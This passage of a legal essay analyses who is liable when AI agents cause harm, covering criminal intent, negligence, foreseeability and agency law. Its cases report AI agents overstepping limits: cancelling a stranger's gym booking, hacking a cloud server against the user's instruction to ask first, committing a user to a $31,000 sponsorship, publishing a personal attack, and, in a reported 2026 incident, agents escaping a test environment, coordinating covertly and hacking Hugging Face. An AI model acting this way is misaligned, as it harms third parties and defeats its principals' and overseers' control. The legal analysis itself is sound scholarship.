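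If a user has an agent knock a competitor's website offline for an hour and the site stays down for a week, the harm is of the kind the user planned. If the agent also publishes the competitor's customer records, that is a different kind of harm. If an engineer falls downstairs on the way to restart the server, the injury is both a different kind of harm and a freak accident. A parallel rule for recklessness compares the actual harm with the risk the person was aware of.

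These rules all start from a harm that someone wanted or at least foresaw. A user who asked for a place in a gym class planned no harm, so there is nothing to compare with the stranger's loss.

### When the one who acts cannot be guilty

Saunders' wife is an early example of what lawyers now call an innocent agent, a person who carries out a crime without being guilty of it. The law treats whoever uses the innocent agent as the person who committed the crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes Glanville Williams's description of the innocent agent as a "puppet". The paper is mostly about AI agents that hire people. An AI agent planning a bombing might pay one person to buy fertiliser and another to rent storage space, without either knowing what the errand was for.

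The doctrine seems to suit AI agents well, since software can't be guilty of anything. One technical problem is that the *Model Penal Code* and the Australian federal Criminal Code both refer to using another *person*, which an AI agent is not. But a court could reach the same result by treating the agent as a tool. A man who murders somebody with a remote-controlled drone commits the crime himself, so a court doesn't need a special doctrine to convict him.

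Either way, the user must have the guilty state of mind. Leo, the invented gym member, typed "get me in, whatever it takes" because he was counting on the agent to remove strangers. If removing them is a crime, he has that state of mind. Like the man who guided the car to the inn, he needn't know which method the agent will use.

A user who asks an AI agent for something lawful doesn't supply the criminal intent if the agent does something illegal. Krook imagines someone who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds out that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks for a report on market trends, and an agent that sends out other agents to copy masses of copyrighted material. If the apple had been poisoned before Saunders bought it, and he had given it to his wife as a treat, the poisoner would have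 been guilty, but neither Saunders nor his wife would have been. Sometimes an AI agent's harm also traces back to someone who intended it, such as an attacker who plants instructions in a web page, but often nobody wanted the harm. *Crimes without criminals* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2025) uses the term "hard AI crime" for the extreme version, harm that no human planned or could even foresee.

Krook concludes that the user with the pyramid scheme isn't liable. That is right for crimes that require intent, but a user who noticed a serious risk and carried on could still be liable for a crime that requires only recklessness. Krook also writes that a user who asks for one crime is responsible for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible, citing *Chan Wing-Siu*. *Jogee* had overturned that rule in England ten years before Krook wrote.

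Mukherjee and Chang would let courts use an agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. This may work quite well for a company that designed the agent, but it is less convincing for a user who typed one sentence, because the persistence of an agent trained by somebody else is weak evidence of what its user wanted.

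### Hallevy's proposal

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010) proposed three ways of dealing with crimes by AI. One treats the AI as an innocent agent, and another would make the AI itself guilty. The remaining one applies the natural and probable consequences rule to programmers and users who didn't intend the offence but should have foreseen it. His example is an autopilot that kills the human pilot because the pilot wants to abandon the mission.

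Hallevy divided these people into two groups. Those who had no criminal aim would be guilty only of a crime of negligence, if the law has one that fits. If someone used the AI to commit one crime and it committed another, that person would be guilty of the second as if they had intended it.

This changes little for the first group. Many countries punish people who kill through gross negligence, but few make it a crime to carelessly alter someone's booking. The proposal therefore poses little threat to ordinary users, although people sometimes read it as one.

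The reasons for the rule's retreat matter in the second group. Suppose a user tells an agent to copy a rival firm's customer list, and the agent also wipes the firm's server. Under Hallevy's rule, the user is guilty of intentionally destroying the data if a reasonable person would have expected the agent to do so. If the user had broken in without an agent and wiped the server by accident, the destruction would have been unintentional. It is hard to see why using an agent should turn the same mistake into a more serious crime. A similar oddity troubled the court in *Jogee*, where the person further from the killing could be convicted with less fault than the killer. This result also conflicts with California's principle of individual culpability.

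Hallevy's best argument is that there may be no one else to punish. Hirsi was guilty of murdering the man in Leicester whatever happened to Jogee, but if a user isn't guilty of what an agent did, perhaps nobody is. Lord Steyn's point about escalation also applies, since agents that meet an obstacle sometimes try something worse. These are good reasons to have *some* offence. The English judges could fall back on manslaughter, and a legislature could similarly make it a crime to run an agent recklessly in other people's accounts, without pretending that the user intended the damage.

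The rule would also be awkward to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as a probable consequence of using an agent. Gless, Silverman and Weigend say that users and programmers can't foresee everything a robot will do, and can be certain only that it will find its own solutions. Users would be guilty of almost anything if they only had to foresee that an agent might do something unlawful, but few would be guilty at all if they had to foresee the particular crime. The wording of the rule matters too. The agent cancelled another member's reservation in two of Aikido's ten tests, which might make such a cancellation "reasonably foreseeable" in California but hardly "probable" in Foster's sense.

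### Utah's one sentence

Utah passed a law on crimes involving generative AI in 2024. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) reported that it would take effect on 1 May. Under the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause a generative AI "to commit the offense".

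The mental element is "intentionally", which Utah defines as having a "conscious objective or desire" to engage in the conduct or cause the result. It is less clear what the user must intend. On a narrow reading, the user must want the AI to commit the offence. On a broad reading, it is enough that the user typed a prompt on purpose and an offence followed, which would cover nearly every user whose agent broke the law. It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to the words "or otherwise causes".

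The narrow reading fits better with the rest of the code. Under another section, a person is guilty only if they acted with the state of mind the offence requires, unless it requires none. So a user who merely prompted carelessly would still not be guilty of an offence that requires intent. StateScoop also understood the law to cover people who intentionally prompt an AI to commit an offence on their behalf.

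On that reading, the provision mainly stops a defendant from arguing that the AI did it. It would apply to Leo if removing people from waitlists were a crime in Utah, but it would not apply to Krook's user with the pyramid scheme.

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may not cover every agent, because it defines the technology partly as being designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. An agent that takes orders over WhatsApp probably qualifies, but one that runs on a server without conversing with anyone might not. Its user could still be guilty under the ordinary law.

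### Which part must be intended

Most crimes have several parts, and a statute may require intent for some but not others. Which parts require intent can matter more than any theory about agents.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the early internet in November 1988 to show how weak the network's security was. He didn't want it to slow the machines down, so it checked whether each computer was already running a copy. Administrators could have stopped the worm by programming their computers to report a copy that wasn't there, so he had it install another one anyway one in every seven times a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Copies piled up and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. When Morris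 saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The federal hacking law at the time applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevented others from using them, if this caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that he had to have intended the harm as well as the access. A federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). An earlier version of the law had repeated the mental requirement before the part about damage, and Congress had removed the repetition, so the judges held that intending the unauthorised access was enough. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

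The worm looks a lot like an agent that went too far, since it did more damage than its author wanted because of how he chose to make it behave. But the crime required intent only for the break-in, and he had sent the worm to break into other people's computers, which it did. Current federal law still has an offence of this kind, alongside more serious ones that require the person to have damaged a computer recklessly or intentionally.

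That structure also helps explain why hacking charges against AI companies looked unlikely in 2026. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't normally intend it to break into anything, whereas the worm was written to do so. Just Security rates the risk of criminal charges against developers as low in general, and quotes a senior Justice Department official who said in 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service, but not the company.

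Courts are also wary of extending the hacking law. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, asked whether a company commits a federal hacking crime when its agent shops on a website for a user against the site's wishes. A federal appeals court has since ruled, at a preliminary stage, that the company in that case probably did not "access" the site at all. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the judges urged caution about extending a criminal hacking law to new technology. The ruling would not protect a company that deliberately sent an agent to break into somebody's computer.

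### What Bird would have had to intend

The closest Australian federal offence to the gym case is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison. Restricted data means data protected by an access control system. The gym's lawyers might have trouble showing that the reservations were restricted, because the cancel command didn't check whose reservation it was. But a system that requires members to log in does control access in some sense.

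If that part were proved, it would be fairly easy to treat Bird as having caused the cancellation, since the law requires only that his conduct contributed substantially to it. The obstacle would be his state of mind, because the offence requires a person to *intend* the access or modification and to *know* that it is unauthorised.

When Bird asked for a class, he intended to make a small change to the gym's data, because every booking makes one. But he apparently didn't know that the agent would get round the booking limit, so he was like the solicitors who didn't know about the £250.

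If the agent cancelled the stranger's reservation while testing the API, before Bird had mentioned the waitlist, Bird neither intended the cancellation nor knew about it. Foster's old rule wouldn't make him liable, because it applies to someone who orders one crime, such as a robbery, and gets another, such as a murder. Bird had only asked for a gym class. The Victorian statute likewise requires that he first encouraged or directed some other offence.

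If the user asked about the waitlist first and hoped the agent would find another flaw in the booking system, he could have intended an unauthorised change without knowing which one. Recklessness about other members' bookings would not be enough for this offence.

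## Negligence and how broadly the harm is described

A man who carelessly dents his neighbour's car while clearing snow off his roof has to pay for the damage, even though he didn't mean to cause it. In a claim for compensation, negligence means only taking less care than a reasonable person would, not the gross carelessness that the *Model Penal Code* requires for criminal negligence. So a stranger who sues the user of an AI agent for negligence doesn't have to prove what the user intended, and winning doesn't show that the user intended anything.

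The stranger does have to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the user's place would have expected harm of that kind. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), foreseeability comes up three times in most American states. A judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty to take care. A jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty, and again when deciding whether the breach was the "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning that it was connected closely enough to the injury for the defendant to have to pay.

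### Three descriptions of one cancellation

Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how we describe it. Here are three descriptions of what happened at Andrew Bird's gym:

- The agent cancelled a stranger's reservation through an interface that didn't check whose reservation it was.
- The agent broke the gym's rules, at another member's expense, to get its user a place.
- The agent left somebody else worse off.

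Hardly any user could have foreseen the cancellation as described in the top line. Anyone could have foreseen the harm as described in the bottom line, since even an ordinary booking may keep somebody else out of a class. If courts always used the narrowest description, users would never be liable. If they always used the broadest, no user could avoid liability by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

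The leading case on this began in Sydney Harbour in 1951, when the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilt furnace oil. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. Earlier English law made a careless person liable for all the direct results. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled that the *kind* of damage had to be foreseeable. Anyone could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf. But the trial judge had found that the ship's operators couldn't reasonably have known it would burn on water, so they didn't have to pay for the fire.

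The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won in 1966. The 1961 decision had treated the fire as unforeseeable, but the evidence in the second case was different. The wharf's owners could hardly have argued that the fire was foreseeable, because their own men had gone on welding near the oil. The shipowners were free to argue this, and they persuaded the judges that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire and had no good reason to take it.

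The exact way the harm comes about matters much less. In a Scottish case from 1963, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he was badly burnt. He won even though nobody could have foreseen an explosion, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. Singapore's courts follow the same rule, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

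Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* has much the same effect. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct negligent. In the official example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter isn't liable for the broken toe, because the reason not to give a child a loaded gun is that it might go off, not that it is heavy.

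American courts can find harm foreseeable even when it results from a strange chain of events. Abungu cites a New York case from 1938 in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

None of this settles how broadly to describe the kind of harm, and judges disagree about it. In England, a council left a rotten boat near some flats. Two boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children would climb on the boat and fall through the planks. In 2000 the House of Lords preferred a broader description, that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt, and the boy won. Lord Hoffmann remarked that one should never underestimate children's ingenuity in finding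 unexpected ways of doing mischief, which could also be said of AI agents.

### Matching the description to the precaution

A sensible way to choose the description is to ask what a careful person would have done differently and which harms that would have prevented.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

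*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the sum, but they do weigh these three things. The formula also shows why the description matters, because a broadly described harm is more probable than any of the particular ways in which it could happen.

Suppose there are 20 ways an agent could wrongly take away another gym member's place, which is worth $50 to the member. Each has a one in a thousand chance of happening, and no two can happen in the same run. Suppose also that typing "never change anyone else's booking" always prevents the loss and takes ten cents' worth of the user's time. (These figures are invented.) If we consider only one of the ways, the unprotected cancel command, the expected loss is 0.001 × $50, or five cents, so the instruction isn't worth typing.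 The same is true of each of the other 19. But the instruction prevents all 20, and their combined expected loss is 0.02 × $50, or $1, so leaving it out is careless.

The harm should therefore be described as "another member wrongly loses a place", because that is what the precaution guards against. The user needn't have heard of an API. The description "somebody is left worse off" is too broad, because no reasonable user would tell an agent never to take a place that anybody else might want.

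The law in Victoria, where Bird lives, follows similar reasoning. A person is negligent only if the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and a reasonable person in their position would have taken precautions against it. When Bird asked for a class, a reasonable user might well not have thought of other members' places, although someone who sells AI products should perhaps foresee more risks than most users. The case for adding a sentence to his instructions was much stronger if he already knew the agent had broken the booking limit when he mentioned the waitlist, and the cancellation came after that.

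Even then, the stranger would probably recover nothing. As Abungu explains, tort law protects people's bodies, property and reputations more strongly than their finances, and a place on a gym waitlist is barely a financial interest. This is a reason not to infer too much from the lack of a lawsuit.

### Broad at the start, detailed later

Abungu proposes using different levels of description at different stages. The proposal concerns personal injury claims against companies that develop AI agents.

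American states differ most over the duty stage. Oregon judges in effect presume that harm was foreseeable. Judges in Iowa and Nebraska also begin by presuming a duty, but public policy can defeat it. New York judges look closely at the facts of the particular case. Abungu objects that New York's approach lets a judge dismiss a reasonable claim before a jury hears it. Kentucky gave up a similar approach for that reason.

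Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. Under the detailed approach, the company that developed the agent can argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error, and may win at once. Abungu would have the judge ask only whether the case involves a personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent that the company developed. If so, the company owed a duty. The jury would then look at the details, such as how carefully the company had tested the agent and whether the hospital had used it properly, and could still find for the company.

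The justification is that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. Abungu notes that they could have used more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees, but preferred the accuracy of large neural networks. This is a little unfair, since nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can read an unfamiliar website and book a class on it. But the argument doesn't depend on there being a transparent alternative, because a company that sells software for its ability to find its own way of doing things is in a weak position to complain when it does so.

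Much less of this applies to users, who didn't design the model and usually can't inspect it, but they do choose how much freedom to give it. Some members of the working group behind IMDA's paper made this point about everyone involved with an agent, including its users. Someone who gives an agent a password and leaves it running overnight has made a small choice about its freedom.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that a broad description of the harm helps to establish that somebody owed a duty. But Yao points out that it doesn't show how to divide the fault when a user, a deployer and a developer could all have foreseen that agents sometimes go wrong.

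### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) would make this kind of reasoning the basis of AI law in general. They start from the worry that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. If AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, people might escape those rules by acting through a program.

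Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone had in mind. They mention reasonable care, strict liability (paying for harm even without being at fault), and rules that presume people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

In American libel law, a public figure who sues a newspaper has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the paper knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule protects people who discuss public affairs from being frightened into silence. A chatbot that falsely says someone committed a crime has no malice and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin would treat it like a defective product and ask whether the people behind it took reasonable steps to prevent such false claims.

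This is persuasive where the aim is to compensate somebody or to make AI safer. But the presumption about foreseeable consequences is risky outside that setting, and English criminal law abandoned a very similar one in 1967. The law presumes intention in order to reach a result, so the presumption isn't evidence of what the user intended. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, but these wouldn't show what the user intended either.

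### When the agent's choice comes in between

A user may reply that the harm resulted from the agent's decision, not from the prompt. Lawyers use the term "intervening act" for a later choice that comes between someone's carelessness and the harm. Such an act sometimes relieves the careless person of liability.

Someone else's later act doesn't always free the first person from liability. In an English case of 1773, Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face and put out his eye. Shepherd had to pay, because the others had only reacted to the danger he had created.

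A free and deliberate choice is more likely to break the link, but not if it is what the defendant should have guarded against. In a 1970 House of Lords case, three officers were supervising young offenders on an island. According to the claim, the officers went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. The judges held that the government could be liable to the other yacht's owner, since careful officers would have expected the boys to try to escape by boat.

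Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI agent's choice can break the causal link. According to Abungu, Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland think an AI's unforeseeable actions often do. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, thinks AI will in many cases count under English law as a tool of whoever controls it. The law firm still regards the effect of a tool's autonomous actions as a novel question. The taskforce's final statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted some of its earlier ones.

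Yao explains that under a California statute, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves simply by saying that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

It seems right to treat an AI agent's choice like the behavior of an animal or the weather, which breaks the causal link between someone's negligence and the harm only if it was extraordinary. When a burglar uses a ladder you left outside, it is fair to blame the burglar, partly because the burglar can be held responsible. An AI agent can't pay damages or learn a lesson from a court. If its choice broke the link as a burglar's does, users and developers could escape liability by delegating more, and the victim would bear the loss. Whether the agent's choice was extraordinary, however, again depends on how it is described.

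### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao tries to avoid relying so heavily on foreseeability by looking at how the user and the agent planned the harmful step. There are three categories:

| Category | Who planned what | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The user controls each step | The ordinary rules for defective products and inadequate warnings apply |
| Joint planning | Usually the user sets the goal and the agent works out the steps | The user, if they controlled or knowingly approved the harmful step; otherwise perhaps the developer or deployer |
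| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the goal or pursues a new one | The developer, for a defective design |

Joint planning also includes a person carrying out the AI's advice, as when lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Yao recounts a March 2026 *New York Times* report that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, while he slept. Yao classes this as joint planning, because the sponsorship was a means to what Heyneman wanted. A request for meetings doesn't authorise a payment of that size, so he wouldn't be liable for the payment unless he had approved it or given the agent a general power to make deals.

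For doubtful cases, Yao gives four questions that a court could answer from the agent's log. Did the user give an overall goal? Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected other people, without asking for confirmation? The second question distinguishes joint planning from drift. A high-risk step creates a duty to ask first, but doesn't change which category the case falls into.

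Tool use is hard to distinguish from joint planning when a user approves every step. Bird approved the email that told the software provider about the flaw, so sending it was close to tool use. But someone who clicked "yes" on every tool call in a run as long as Aikido's would formally have controlled each step, yet probably wouldn't have read most of the calls.

The border with drift is harder to place. If Bird asked about moving up the waitlist and the agent then cancelled the stranger's reservation, the cancellation was plainly a means to his goal, so it counts as joint planning. If the agent had already cancelled it while testing the API, the answer depends on what his goal was. Removing somebody from a waitlist doesn't follow naturally from "book a class", but it does from "get Bird into popular classes" if the agent was finding out what it could do for him. Yao's test was supposed to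 reduce the need to choose between broad and narrow descriptions of the harm, but here we have to make the same choice about the goal.

This matters less to Bird than to the developer, since he would probably avoid liability either way on Yao's approach. I think that approach is too lenient, at least toward users who had a warning. Yao compares joint planning to hiring an independent contractor, such as a builder. The customer is usually not responsible for the builder's careless methods, but a customer who hires a builder they know to be reckless can be liable for that choice. A user is in a similar position if they have watched an agent break one rule and then give it another job that encourages it to break more.

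### A class that opens at midnight

Between March and May 2026, more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community discussed a hypothetical case very similar to Bird's. The case appeared in IMDA's paper about three months before ABC reported on the gym.

A woman uses a company's AI agent as a personal assistant. She tells it to ask permission before sensitive or high-impact actions, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The document with her personal details is on a cloud provider's server, which is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the server, which causes more downtime and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers become victims of identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as high-impact. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

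The group agreed that carelessness by anyone involved could foreseeably cause damage. They were less sure that the user or the companies owed a duty to the cloud provider and its customers, because Singapore law also requires a close enough relationship between the two sides. In a famous American case from 1928 that raised a similar problem, a railway guard made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. She lost because the guard couldn't have foreseen any danger to her. Harm to the stranger at Bird's gym was much easier to foresee than harm to the cloud provider's customers, since anyone who thinks about overtaking people on a waitlist is thinking about the people ahead.

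One suggestion for the standard of care was to compare the woman with a "reasonable non-technical user", who might add safeguards to the prompt, as she did, and monitor the agent. But some questioned how much monitoring it was fair to expect, because an agent that needs constant supervision saves no work. It is hard to see what more she could have been expected to do without staying up until midnight to book the class herself.

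Even if she worded her safeguards carelessly, her carelessness might not have caused the harm. The agent knew she wanted it to ask and went ahead anyway, so better wording might have made no difference. The group was cautious about this inference because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision.

Members disagreed most sharply about what counts as foreseeable. Hacking a server is arguably an abnormal escalation from running everyday errands. But some members thought that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who uses one has foreseen that it may do something they can't predict. Taken literally, this would make users liable for anything their agent does, and the paper acknowledges that the argument needs a defined type of harm.

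One member thought the difficulty mostly concerns the *method* of harm, which the law ignores. In the member's example, a company that runs a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other people's accounts, but does expect that it could lose money. This example describes the harm too broadly, because it counts both trading losses and theft as "financial loss". The company expects losses from bad trades, which fall on itself or on clients who accepted the risk. Theft harms strangers who never accepted that risk.

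The group also considered what would happen if everyone had taken reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. Negligence law would then leave the loss with the victims, while strict liability would compensate them. Some members compared an agent to water that bursts out of a reservoir and floods a neighbour's mine, for which English law has held landowners liable since 1868. Others didn't think an AI agent was dangerous enough to justify strict liability. They also worried that careful companies would pay as much as careless ones, and that users who never had to pay would stop being careful.

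### California's case against OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, coordinating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 agents took part, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

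California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, so the state doesn't have to prove each element of a negligence case. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

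Bonta describes the danger broadly. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks, and that it tested them in a flawed environment without the safeguards it adds to its public products. The attack is much harder to foresee if it is described narrowly. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of separated agents would find a way to talk to each other and then break into that particular company using stolen credentials and a flaw nobody knew about.

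The precaution test favours the broad description. A secure testing environment and close monitoring would guard against an escape to any target by any method, so OpenAI didn't need to predict which target or method the agents would choose. Bonta also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If he can prove that, it is his best evidence, because the attack would then be another instance of what was already happening.

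Another of his figures is less useful on this point. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint's introduction doesn't specify how many of those incidents came before the attack. Incidents after the attack can't show what the company should have expected in July.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. This reply hurts OpenAI on foreseeability, because a reasonable lab would expect a problem that every lab knows about, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. Showing that other labs were no more careful would not be enough in a negligence case either, because courts can find a whole industry's usual practice inadequate.

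Unlike an ordinary user, OpenAI had trained the models, built the testing environment and decided which safeguards to leave out, as well as giving the agents their task. So it can't say, as Bird could, that somebody else knew far more about what the agent might do.

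## Authority given beforehand and approval given afterwards

A shopkeeper may have to pay for goods that her assistant ordered without telling her, even if she took every care in choosing the assistant. Under agency law, the law on people who act for others, the shopkeeper is the principal. Whether she is bound usually depends on what she said and did, and what other people could reasonably conclude from it, rather than on what she secretly wanted. Gervais and Nay note that agency law regularly holds principals to acts they did not expect or want.

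Contract law works in much the same way. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case that Gervais and Nay cite, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously. A court could likewise hold a user to a deal an AI agent made without finding that the user meant to make it.

### Authority and scope of employment

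The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) gives the usual definitions. An assistant has **actual authority** to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. His authority includes the ordinary steps involved, even if she doesn't mention them.

**Apparent authority** depends on what the other side reasonably believes. Suppose the shopkeeper privately tells her manager never to spend more than $500, and he places a $900 order with a supplier who has dealt with him for years. She has to pay, because she put him in a job where suppliers would expect him to have authority to place such an order. The manager can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, since the supplier's belief must come from something the shopkeeper did.

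**Scope of employment** determines when an employer must compensate people an employee has injured. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked a man down in the City of London and broke his leg. The cart's owner called witnesses to show that the cart had no reason to be in the City and that his servants must therefore have taken it there for their own purposes. The judge told the jury that a master is liable if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, even against orders, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the injured man £30.

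American judges later broadened the rule. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. For no known reason, he turned some wheels on the dock wall, which let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its supports, and part of the dock sank. The sailor was clearly not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable. He reasoned that an enterprise should pay for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that sailors coming back drunk are a familiar risk of running ships. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

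### Agents with no beliefs and no wages

According to the *Restatement*'s comments, a computer program is only an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be an agent in the legal sense. Courts can still borrow rules from agency law, but some suit software better than others.

Apparent authority needs almost no change to cover AI agents, because it depends on what the other side believes. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, so a court would have to ask instead what a sensible human assistant would have understood. That seems workable, since it is close to the test of what the user's words and circumstances convey.

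The rule about frolics is harder to apply to an AI agent. We can tell when an employee stops doing his job and goes to see a friend because he has a life outside work, which an AI agent lacks. Yao calls an agent's drift to a new goal a "computational frolic", but an agent that seems to have drifted may be overdoing its job rather than abandoning it.

Yao discusses a case from February 2026, in which a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to fix bugs and write blog posts, and had not read the article before it was published. Yao thinks the agent had begun to drift when it wrote the attack. But the maintainer was blocking the job the agent had been given, so under *Joel* the article looks more like a detour than a frolic. The operator's position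 is even worse under *Bushey*, because an unfair article is a characteristic risk of letting software publish things that nobody has read.

One advantage of *Bushey* is that it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. However, Friendly was writing about enterprises, which profit from their activities and can insure against the risks. That describes a company that runs hundreds of agents, but not a man who wants to get into a gym class.

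Yao's comparison of agents to independent contractors also has a weakness. Whether a worker is a contractor or an employee depends largely on who controls how the work is done. Applied strictly, this test would reward inattention, because a user who closely supervised and corrected an agent would look like an employer, while one who left it unsupervised would look like a contractor's customer.

A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the person he misled. An AI agent earns no wages and has no money to do this, so either the user or the person who was misled must bear the loss.

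### A sponsorship agreed overnight

The Davos case shows how much these rules can differ. An agent committed Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a March *New York Times* report, gives the fullest account. Heyneman, who founded a tiny San Francisco technology startup, asked the agent one evening in January to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business leaders and politicians, then went to bed. The agent ran on Tasklet, made by Shortwave, another San Francisco startup.

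While Heyneman slept, the agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a speaking slot or at least some coffee meetings. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it had also agreed to the sponsorship, against Heyneman's original instructions.

When Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying almost €4,000 just to attend. He later left a gadget made by his company in a hotel lobby, and the police briefly arrested him while they worked out whether it was dangerous.

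The agent had no actual authority to agree to the sponsorship. Heyneman's request covered messages and probably coffee. Even without his instructions to the contrary, no sensible assistant would have committed a tiny startup to $31,000 without asking.

Apparent authority is a closer question. The Star does not report whether the businessman knew that he was dealing with software. If the messages came in Heyneman's name and read as though he had written them, the businessman could reasonably have taken the acceptance as Heyneman's own. Heyneman had set up the agent and let it contact people on his behalf. The hour wouldn't have seemed suspicious, since night in San Francisco is the working day in Switzerland. If the businessman knew he was texting a bot, he had more reason to check before relying on its promise. He might also have expected a signed contract for a sum like that.

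Scope of employment concerns injuries, not promises, so it would have mattered only if the agent had wronged somebody, for example by lying about the company to get the slot. Heyneman couldn't easily have called that conduct a frolic, because the agent was working on his errand throughout. A bad bargain or an exaggerated sales pitch would also meet the *Bushey* test, because one would expect such things from an agent sent out to negotiate.

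Nobody appears to have taken the dispute to court, and Swiss law might have governed it. Still, on the most natural reading of the facts, Heyneman might have owed the money despite not intending the sponsorship and having forbidden something like it.

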